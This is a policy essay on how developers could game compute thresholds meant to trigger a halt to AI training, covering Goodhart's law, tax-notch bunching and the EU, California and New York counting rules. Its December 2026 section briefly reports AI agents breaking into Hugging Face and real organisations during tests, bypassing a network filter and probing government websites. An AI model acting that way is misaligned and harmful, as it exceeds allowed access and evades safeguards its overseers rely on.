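# Gaming the Indicators That Would Trigger a Halt to AI Training

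## What a training halt trigger is, and which indicators have been proposed

A training halt trigger is a value of some measurable quantity at which AI developers would have to stop training more powerful models. Some researchers want such triggers because they think sufficiently capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe. Nobody can measure that danger directly, so these researchers use a proxy indicator for dangerous capability, most often the amount of computation used in training.

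Training compute can be a loose proxy for a model's capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its language model DeepSeek-V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a third of the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Yet *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) placed DeepSeek-V3 near the state of the art as of August 2025, when most of the leading models had been trained with more compute than the EU threshold. A regulator who checked only whether training compute exceeded that threshold would have missed DeepSeek-V3.

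### Training, inference and the operations they use

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model does well on data. Pre-training comes first and is usually the largest run, using a huge body of general text and other material. Post-training then refines the model, for instance through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. Inference is running the finished model, which happens each time someone asks it something.

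Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a machine can do each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, an AI chip that runs at 312 trillion operations a second and so completes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 5,300 of these chips ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

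Proposals for a halt target training because inference is much harder to police. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a handful. Its weights (the parameters stored as a file) are easy to copy, and a government that deletes a dangerous model has no good way to prove to a rival that no copy survives. A trigger therefore has to act before the dangerous model exists, which rules out many otherwise sensible indicators.

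Compute passes that test, and there is also evidence that it tracks capability. Experiments have found scaling laws that relate the compute spent on pre-training to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data. These are usually power laws, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by a roughly constant proportion. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks, and better performance with more scope for harm. These are all correlations, and the last is the weakest, since a large model may be harmless and a small one may be very good at something dangerous.

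Heim and Koessler accept this but still think compute is the best metric available for a first pass. A developer can estimate it before a run starts, at little cost, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model. They want to use it as an initial filter that selects models for closer examination, and they argue that compute alone should generally not decide what a developer must then do. A halt triggered by a compute count uses it to make that decision. With a filter, later tests can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold, whereas a ban includes no later test unless its drafters add one. Neither approach catches a dangerous model that stays below the threshold.

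### Ceilings, reporting thresholds and conditional halts

A ceiling bans training above a set amount. A reporting threshold allows training past a set amount but requires the developer to inform a regulator and take on extra duties. Some proposals fall between the two and require a licence to train past a certain point. A conditional halt lets training continue until an indicator reaches its trigger, and then the parties to the agreement must stop.

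Every compute threshold now in law triggers reporting or similar duties. Compute ceilings exist only in proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four specify numbers. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, these are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025.

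| Rule or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk; developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties and incident reports, with heavier duties for large companies | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar transparency and incident duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
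| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Developer had to notify the government, share safety-test results and report on security | Rescinded January 2025 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴; 10²³ for post-training | Ban; approval and monitoring from 10²² | Draft agreement |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Ban | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | Ban; licence from 10²⁵ | Proposal |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Ban; licence from 10²⁵ | Proposal |

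The figures are not strictly comparable because the rules differ on which kinds of training count toward the total. The proposed ceilings still range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a factor of a thousand, although people with broadly similar worries wrote all of them. Training DeepSeek-V3 would be illegal under one of the four proposals and, based on its compute, would need no licence under the other three.

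### The draft agreement with the lowest ceiling

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, set their limit low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They would rather limit capability itself, but no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they use compute as "an available proxy". They chose 10²⁴ because they expect models below it to be safe with current algorithms, and because it leaves a buffer in case algorithms improve. By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025.

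The draft sets a separate limit on post-training because of those older models. Many of their weights are public, so no agreement could stop people from using them, but the drafters think one could stop people from improving them a great deal. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement therefore counts as post-training, with a ceiling of 10²³ operations. To prevent arguments about the unit, the draft requires developers to count operations either as the equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format or as the raw total in whatever format they used, whichever is higher.

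Between 10²² and the ceiling, a developer must report a run before it starts and hand over the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total compute. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. Below 10²², developers need no permission, and the draft limits the size of unmonitored chip clusters so that a much larger run on them would take impractically long.

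Under this scheme, the agreement's technical body can pause one training run or a whole class of runs if monitoring finds worrisome capabilities or behaviour. The pause lasts until the body judges that the runs can safely continue. Article IV, which grants this power, sets no test score that would trigger a pause, so officials would decide what counts as worrisome. The head of the technical body can also change the compute thresholds immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless it is approved by the Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

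The draft also restricts research into better training methods. This is its most controversial part, and the authors say they dislike it but see no alternative. If the agreement limited only compute, models would keep improving through better algorithms.

Scher and colleagues argue against letting training continue until warning signs appear, because the field cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will arrive and a halt that waits for them may start too late. Barnett reasons similarly but has a more modest aim. He wants governments to keep the ability to impose a halt if they come to believe they need one, and he leaves the trigger to their judgement. An early ceiling gives up useful systems based on a guess, as its drafters acknowledge. The choice depends on whether tests could give enough warning and whether governments would act on it. If so, a conditional halt would give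 up much less.

### Indicators other than compute

Heim and Koessler review several alternatives and note that some of them track risk more closely than compute does. They are also harder to measure, or become measurable only later. The main candidates are:

- Capability tests, which examine what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology. These come closest to the thing that matters, but the tester needs a model to test.
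- Company size, usually in the form of revenue or spending. California's SB 53 already reserves some duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.
- The share of AI research that AI systems do themselves. Barnett and Scher and colleagues both treat automated AI research as a point after which restraint becomes far more difficult, so a rising share would be an early sign.
- Chips and electricity. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips from a very concentrated supply chain, and the buildings that house them draw a lot of power. Miotti and Aguirre would cap the speed of computing clusters as well as the size of training runs.

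Another option is effective compute, which multiplies the actual operations by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. It corrects for the main weakness of a raw count but requires an agreed estimate of that gain. China may also use criteria other than compute. An early draft of a Chinese AI law, which Heim and Koessler cite, lists training compute as only one criterion for "critical AI".

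### Drift, lawful avoidance and concealment

An indicator can fail in three ways, and a rule-maker needs a different remedy for each.

Drift happens when an indicator weakens without anyone cheating. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given capability fall about threefold each year. At that pace, a model as good as DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, could be trained within a 10²⁴ ceiling after one year. Heim and Koessler call this a gradual advance in technique and distinguish it from circumvention. Anyone who follows published models can see drift, and the remedy is to lower the ceiling or slow the research.

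In lawful avoidance, a developer deliberately lowers its reading on an indicator without breaking any rule. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, partly because later training has usually been small by comparison. Under such a rule, a developer that moved effort from pre-training into post-training could report a smaller total for an equally capable model without hiding anything. A regulator that asked for the right declarations could notice this from honest answers and then change the definition.

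Concealment means false declarations or hidden facilities. Better definitions don't prevent it, and a rule-maker has to rely on inspectors, intelligence services and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same distinction when they assess detection. They judge that outsiders could find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents (a unit of computing capacity based on one Nvidia H100 chip) if the owner made no effort to hide them. But they cannot rule out that an owner could hide a site of up to 100,000.

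### What exists in December 2026

Going into December 2026, no international trigger for a training halt is known to exist. The nearest thing is a hotline for AI incidents, which Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up at their Washington summit in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The hotline would need a more modest threshold, for notification. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo explained that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other.

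The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

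The meeting supported his view. Chinese state agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the market-news site BigGo Finance, reports that the two sides agreed on such guardrails, but also that Trump said they discussed superintelligence without settling what the word means. This is thin evidence that they agreed on any limit.

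Companies stopped some of their own training in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it described pausing its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

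In September, OpenAI paused training again, this time all training in which its most capable models use tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the decision to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during a training run. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

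Only one of these stops clearly followed a capability threshold. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for cyber-attack ability in its safety framework. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September the company confirmed the Critical rating. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers, but only a small group of testers could use its full cyber capabilities.

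Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell short, which was closer to a conditional halt. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

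## Why an indicator weakens once a halt depends on it

Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge reflects how much a developer can lose by stopping while competitors carry on. Under a binding halt, a developer would face the same loss but could instead avoid halting by keeping its indicator reading below the trigger. The more it would lose by halting, the more effort this is worth, and that effort makes the reading less reliable.

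Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The link between training compute and capability is a regularity of this kind. Researchers found it among developers whose only reason to limit their compute was its cost.

### Four ways a proxy fails

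*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal, can see only a metric, and permits anything that meets a cut-off on that metric. In a halt based on compute, the goal is to prevent dangerous capability, the metric is compute, and the regulator permits any run below the trigger.

In regressional Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting by the metric also selects for noise. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, measured this noise by estimating several models' training compute from their test scores and comparing the estimates with the known figures. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train but scored like a model that took 1.5 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V2, a predecessor of DeepSeek-V3, took 1.0 × 10²⁴ and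 scored like a model that took 4.6 × 10²⁴. Meta's Llama-3 405B scored worse than its compute suggested. Even if nobody cheats, people who want the strongest legal model under a compute ceiling will choose one that does unusually well for its compute.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that held in the observed range fails outside it. The link between compute and test scores was estimated from models that answer straight away. Reasoning models first work through a problem at length, which uses much more inference compute. Epoch AI does not estimate their training compute from scores because the relationship may be different. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that OpenAI's deep research, a tool built on the reasoning model o3, may well outperform a system pre-trained on 10²⁶ operations while technically staying below that figure.

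In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between an indicator and what it is meant to track. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, which then change the wind. Something similar could happen with compute. Well-funded developers have more chips, but they also have better researchers and better data, so part of the correlation between compute and capability comes from money. If a ceiling limits their chips, developers can spend the money on researchers and data instead.

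Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A developer could respond to a compute trigger by building on an existing model instead of training a new one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that distillation and model reuse can give comparable capabilities for substantially less compute. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warned that compute thresholds could encourage developers to game them instead of addressing risks. This incentive is real, although Cohere has an interest in the matter because it develops AI models.

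*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this classification on the grounds that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection seems right, since noise exists before anyone writes a rule. The distinction between noise and gaming still matters to a rule-maker because a fixed safety margin can absorb noise, whereas gaming grows with the penalty.

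*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the effect of optimizing a metric depends on how the gap between the metric and the goal is distributed. Optimizing the metric eventually becomes useless if very large gaps are rare enough, and can become harmful if they are more common. A training method that suddenly cut the compute needed for some capability fiftyfold would create one of these very large gaps.

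### The jump at the threshold

A ceiling or a reporting threshold makes the burden on a developer jump at a single point. Economists call such a jump a notch, and it gives anyone slightly above that point a reason to move below it.

Suppose a developer plans a run somewhat above a threshold T. It will stay under T if the value of the capability it loses, plus the cost of rearranging its plans, is less than the cost of crossing. The following numbers are invented, but they show how the size of the penalty matters:

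- T is 10²⁵ operations, and each tenfold increase in training compute is worth $1 billion to the developer after it has paid for the chips. Halving a run then costs it about $300 million.
- Shrinking a planned run costs $5 million in wasted preparation.
- Crossing T costs $20 million if the rule requires a report and $500 million if it requires a halt.

Shrinking a planned run of 2 × 10²⁵ to fit under the threshold would cost a developer about $306 million. The developer would rather file a report than do that, but it would rather shrink the run than face a halt. A reporting rule makes shrinking worthwhile only for runs planned within about 3.5% of the threshold, while a halt makes it worthwhile for runs planned at up to 3.1 times the threshold.

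So far the rule has worked, because the developer has trained a weaker model. Now suppose the developer can spend $50 million to rearrange its training and keep half of the capability it would otherwise lose, for example by moving work into a kind of training that the rule doesn't cover.

| Consequence of crossing T | Runs worth shrinking | Runs worth rearranging at $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Report ($20 million) | Up to 1.035 × T | None |
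| Halt ($500 million) | Up to 3.1 × T | Up to 7.9 × T |

Rearranging training to stay under a threshold is never worthwhile when crossing it only requires a report, because filing the report is easier. It becomes worthwhile when crossing the threshold would trigger a halt. Developers' good behaviour under today's reporting thresholds is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if the same thresholds triggered a halt.

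*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) reaches a related result for a different rule. It models a developer that must open its AI model to a set degree or risk a penalty. When the developer complies, it opens the model exactly as far as required. If the requirement and the penalty are both too high, it does not release the model at all.

### Bunching in tax records

If people move down to avoid a notch, a surplus of cases should appear just below it and a shortage just above. Economists call the surplus bunching. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, looked for bunching in the records of everyone who filed personal income tax in Pakistan between 2006 and 2008.

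Each Pakistani tax bracket applied its own rate to a person's whole income, so the bill jumped at every cut-off. Suppose the rate is 10% up to 100,000 rupees and 12% above. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 90,000, but someone who earns 101,000 keeps only 88,880. Anyone who earns between 100,000 and about 102,270 would keep more by earning exactly 100,000, and Kleven and Waseem call this range the dominated region. To measure bunching, they fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of incomes away from the cut-offs and compared it with the actual number of people near the cut-offs.

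Self-employed people bunched sharply below every notch, or jump in tax, and wage earners did so less. When a 2008 reform gave wage earners the option of a schedule without jumps, their bunching disappeared, which is good evidence that the jumps had caused it. By one of Kleven and Waseem's approximations, the income range from which people move widens in proportion to the square root of the jump, so a jump four times as large doubles the range. The exact relationship would differ for AI developers, but in both settings a larger penalty affects cases further past the threshold.

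About 90% of Pakistani wage earners in dominated regions stayed there, as did 50 to 80% of the self-employed, even though they could have had more money for less work. Kleven and Waseem attribute much of this to people not understanding or not noticing the tax rules, and experienced filers were less likely to make the mistake. AI developers are few, have lawyers and know the thresholds in advance, so they would probably respond more fully than Pakistani taxpayers did.

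Pakistan also taxed people at a higher rate if more than half of their income came from self-employment. Kleven and Waseem found a surplus of people just under half, which suggests that taxpayers moved income from one category to the other. A rule that counts one kind of training and ignores another creates a similar opportunity to shift compute.

### Bunching in the published model data

No published study appears to have tested for bunching under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and no developer is known to have said it kept a run below either figure. The available data probably can't settle the question.

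Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ operations as of mid-2025. Six of them have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, where there should be a gap if developers were avoiding the threshold. But the EU's duties for these models began to apply only in August 2025, so their developers had less reason to avoid it. The list also leaves out models just below the threshold, although Epoch AI names another 22 that it thinks are below but cannot confidently rule out.

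Measurement error is a larger obstacle. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Errors that large would spread any surplus just below the threshold across both sides of it. Kleven and Waseem used administrative records because survey data often contain too much error to reveal bunching. Epoch AI's estimates can also depend heavily on judgement. The developer of Inflection-2.5 reported using 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which comes to 8.4 × 10²⁴ by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵, because the model outperformed an earlier one with that much compute.

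There were too few models at 10²⁶ for a test. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first to pass that level, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected that around 30 models would have done so by the start of 2027.

A regulator could get better data by collecting declarations from below the trigger. Pakistan's tax authority had records of people on both sides of each cut-off, but a regulator that collects declarations only from developers above a threshold cannot see a surplus of runs just beneath it. Three of the four proposals with numerical ceilings would solve this, because they also require a licence or monitoring from a hundredth of the ceiling, which would cover runs that developers had shrunk to fit just under the ceiling.

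### Why a manipulable number deserves less weight

A rule-maker who expects gaming could correct for it, for instance by measuring how compute relates to capability after the rule takes effect and adjusting the trigger. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that it is better to rely on the indicator even less than the new data would justify.

In their model, a decision-maker wants to know a true value for each person but sees only a number that the person can change. People differ in gaming ability, which is how far they will move the number for a given reward. The decision-maker multiplies the number by a weight, called β, and bases the decision on the result. The number a person produces is

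x = η + mβγ

where η is the true value, γ is gaming ability and m is how easy the number is to manipulate. A larger β gives people more reason to game, and x then reveals less about η.

In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, the weight that fits the data before anyone games the indicator is 1. Once a decision-maker uses that weight, people change their behaviour and it no longer fits. If she keeps re-estimating, she settles at 0.68, the weight that fits the data it produces. The best weight is lower still, at 0.59.

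The reason is that at 0.68 she is already making the best use of the data she has, so a small reduction in the weight barely lowers accuracy. The same reduction weakens everyone's incentive to game, and the resulting gain in information outweighs that loss. But if she lowers the weight too far, she loses more by ignoring useful data than she gains from reduced gaming, so the weight never falls to zero.

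This result depends mainly on people differing in gaming ability. If everyone shifted the number by the same amount, the decision-maker could subtract it and lose no information. She must also be able to commit to a weight. At a weight of 0.59 people game less, so the data improve and a weight of 0.74 would now fit them best. If she raises it, the gaming returns. A treaty that fixes how officials may use a compute count would make it easier to resist raising the weight than a rule that lets them adjust it each year.

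One exception may matter for AI. Developers want low readings, and those planning the largest runs may also be the best at lowering them. Readings would then crowd together, so a small difference between two developers' readings could hide a large underlying difference. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the best weight can then be higher than 1 if the gaming is mild, though still lower than the weight re-estimating would produce.

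The model covers decisions that change smoothly with the number, and a halt is all or nothing, so the result applies only by analogy. The analogy suggests not making the whole penalty depend on one reading. Duties could rise in several steps, or a compute count could trigger an examination and leave the decision to halt to other evidence, much like the filter Heim and Koessler recommend. The Pakistani reform gives this some support, since Kleven and Waseem found no statistically significant bunching when tax rates changed gradually instead of making the whole bill jump.

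### Three questions for every indicator

A developer deciding whether to game a trigger has to weigh how much capability it can keep by doing so, how much money and effort that takes, and how likely someone is to find out. These three questions apply to any indicator.

The undercount factor is the training compute a rule assumes a capability needs, divided by the compute the rule counts. Qwen-2.5 72B scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations but took 7.9 × 10²⁴, a factor of about 1.9. DeepSeek-V2 has a factor of 4.6. In the invented example, a developer that planned a run of 4 × 10²⁵ and rearranged it to fit under 10²⁵ would end up with the capability of a 2 × 10²⁵ run, a factor of 2. A developer that trained a smaller model instead would have a factor of 1. For indicators other than compute, the equivalent measure is how much capability a developer can gain without changing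 the indicator's reading.

A developer that finds a more efficient training method saves money and lowers its compute reading at the same time. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that compute is an expense, so developers have a strong incentive to get the same results with less of it even without regulation. By contrast, a bank that stays small to avoid rules for large banks has to turn away business.

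In the example, suppose that a developer caught rearranging a run faces the same $500 million halt. Once the chance of discovery passes about 40%, rearranging is never the developer's best option, and it does better to shrink the run or accept the halt. That chance depends on whether anyone besides the developer holds the relevant records. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate training compute, one from the hardware used and one from the model's parameters. An inspector with access to both sets of records could compare them. Outsiders who have only the finished model could compare its test scores with its declared compute, but with an average error of 2.2 they would struggle to tell an undercount factor of 2 from noise.

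## Which computation the rules count as training

To compare a developer's records with its declaration, an inspector first has to know what computation the declaration should include. The EU AI Act sets its threshold on the "cumulative" computation used for training. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the law, gives pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model) as examples.

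An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) goes into much more detail. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

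### The European annex, item by item

As a general rule, the Commission says developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to a model's capabilities. It classifies particular kinds of compute as follows.

| Kind of compute | Counted? | Reason the Commission gives |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes | It contributes to capability |
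| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes | The developer needed the full set to select the best |
| Training weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes | None |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No | It may be impossible to tell from other public data |
| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic work | No | It does not improve the model |
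| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No | None |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | None |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | None |

The rule on discarded samples matters because developers can generate much more data than they keep. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute used to generate all 100 counts. If only the 10 counted, the total would omit nine-tenths of that compute.

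A reward model scores another model's answers to provide the signal for reinforcement learning. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the reward model. Under the general rule, developers should probably count the compute used to run it during reinforcement learning, but the annex does not cover this case.

Publishing a synthetic dataset removes the compute used to generate it from the total. This is lawful, and anyone can see the dataset, but the developer also gives its training material to competitors, which probably limits how often developers would publish data just to lower a count.

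The European Commission changed its treatment of research after consulting the public. Its earlier draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), excluded research, prototypes and test runs that took place before the main pre-training run. The final text excludes an early experiment only if nothing passes from it to the finished model except what the researchers learned.

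### Distilled models and a conflicting reading

The law firm DLA Piper advised in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that developers of distilled or quantised models must take into account the operations that went into the original model. Quantising a model means storing its parameters in a less precise number format so that it needs fewer computing resources to run.

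For distillation, this contradicts the annex, under which developers need not count the training of a "parent model", its term for the teacher. The European Commission's help desk for the AI Act gives the same answer, saying that developers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the model that generates it. DLA Piper is probably right about quantised models, because they inherit the original's weights and the Commission counts the training that produced inherited weights.

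A student model falls under both rules if a developer builds it from part of its teacher's weights and then trains it on the teacher's outputs. The rule on inherited weights would count the computation used to train the teacher, but the rule on distillation would not, and the Commission does not explain which one takes precedence.

A student model could also fall under its teacher's legal duties even if the teacher's compute isn't counted toward it. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run as further development of the same model, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. If the same company makes both models, the student might therefore count as a version of the teacher. But a student with its own large pre-training run looks more like a new model, so this would not cover every student.

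The annex appears unchanged since 2025. The European Commission's guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, and its download page still listed the same guidelines in late August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them both 18 July 2026 and 28 April 2026, but this is probably an error rather than a sign of a new edition. The EU amended the AI Act itself in July 2026, but none of the changes that Mayer Brown lists affects how developers count compute.

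### Estimating the total

Developers may choose how to estimate their compute, and the Commission describes two methods. One multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The other starts from the model. For many large language models,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.

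For example, a model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The hardware method gives the same figure for 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for four weeks at half of their peak speed, which the Commission puts at 989 trillion operations a second per chip. If the developer assumes that the chips reached 40% of peak speed instead, the estimate drops to 4.8 × 10²⁴. Outsiders would struggle to challenge that assumption because the developer holds the chip logs.

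The European Commission accepts an estimate if the developer judges it accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The draft had allowed approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. The Commission explains that precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training ends. Developers must document their assumptions and the resulting uncertainty.

With a margin of 30% of the reported figure, a developer that reports just under 10²⁵ operations could have used almost 1.3 × 10²⁵. This may be tolerable for a reporting threshold. A halt rule could instead require the reported figure plus the margin to stay below the trigger, so the same developer could report at most about 7.7 × 10²⁴.

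### When another company modifies the model

The AI Act places its duties on a model's provider, which is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. A company that significantly modifies another provider's model becomes a provider too. As an indicative threshold, the Commission counts a modification as significant if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

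Companies often don't know the original model's training compute. If they cannot estimate it, they use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it does not. The Commission prefers a relative test because a given change takes more compute on a larger model.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that this should happen only in exceptional circumstances, so that most companies can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. DLA Piper doubts that a third is the right threshold, because it has seen companies materially change a model's capabilities with fine-tuning that used far less compute.

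The final test also misses a case that the draft covered. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ is over the 10²⁵ threshold, but the modification is only 31% of the original. Under the draft, the second company would have had the duties that come with systemic risk because of the combined total. Under the final text it would normally have none of them, and the first company is not responsible for the second company's change. The Commission could still find the change significant, since the one-third test is only indicative, but someone would first have to bring the case to its attention.

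A halt would probably need a much lower limit. A third of the compute that trained DeepSeek-V3 is 10²⁴ operations, which is ten times what Scher and colleagues would allow for all further training of an existing model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 counts the computation used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model. It also counts operations on whole numbers, which the EU's unit leaves out. The law does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or reward models, so it is unclear whether a "training run" includes them.

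The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, as long as the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The state removed this clause in March 2026. No official is known to have given a specific reason. The March amendments brought the act closer to California's SB 53, which has no such clause, so the most likely explanation is that New York wanted its rules to match California's.

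The clause applied to a student model because of its teacher, regardless of how many operations training the student took, so it would have covered small students far below 10²⁶. To enforce it, New York would have had to establish which model the developer had used as the teacher, and the developer could have disputed that.

### Relabelling

Relabelling means assigning compute to a category that the rule does not count. Some of this is ordinary bookkeeping, because developers do run experiments and tests. Relabelling becomes concealment when the label misdescribes what the compute was used for.

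A developer may leave an exploratory run out of its training compute total if it reuses only what it learned from the run. If it reuses the run's weights, or trains on private data that the run generated, the run's compute counts. Outsiders cannot distinguish the two cases by power use or chip hours, because the machines do the same work in both. An inspector would need the saved copies of the model, the list of data for the final run and the code that loaded them. The engineers who did the work would also know whether the weights or data were reused.

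A company could also describe the whole model as research, since the AI Act does not apply to models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. The European Commission's help desk explains that internal use brings a model under the Act at least when it is essential to a product or service for others, or when it affects the rights of people in the EU. That may be enough for a law about products, but the trigger for a halt would have to apply to training, whether or not the developer plans a release. SB 53 comes closer because it defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above its threshold.

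To evaluate a model, a developer runs it on many tasks and grades the answers. Reinforcement learning involves much the same computation, but the grades are then used to change the model. If a developer keeps the answers from an evaluation and later trains on them, they become private synthetic data, and the Commission's rule would seem to count the computation that produced them. Only the developer's data records would show that the answers had been used for training.

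A rule-maker could avoid this problem by counting all evaluations, but that would penalise developers for testing their models. A better rule would keep the exemption and require developers to log what happens to evaluation outputs, so that inspectors could check whether any appear in the training data.

A company may release an update to an older model under a new name. The Commission ignores the name and treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, so a developer can't restart the count of training computation with each release. Later reinforcement learning adds to the total, even after the model is on the market.

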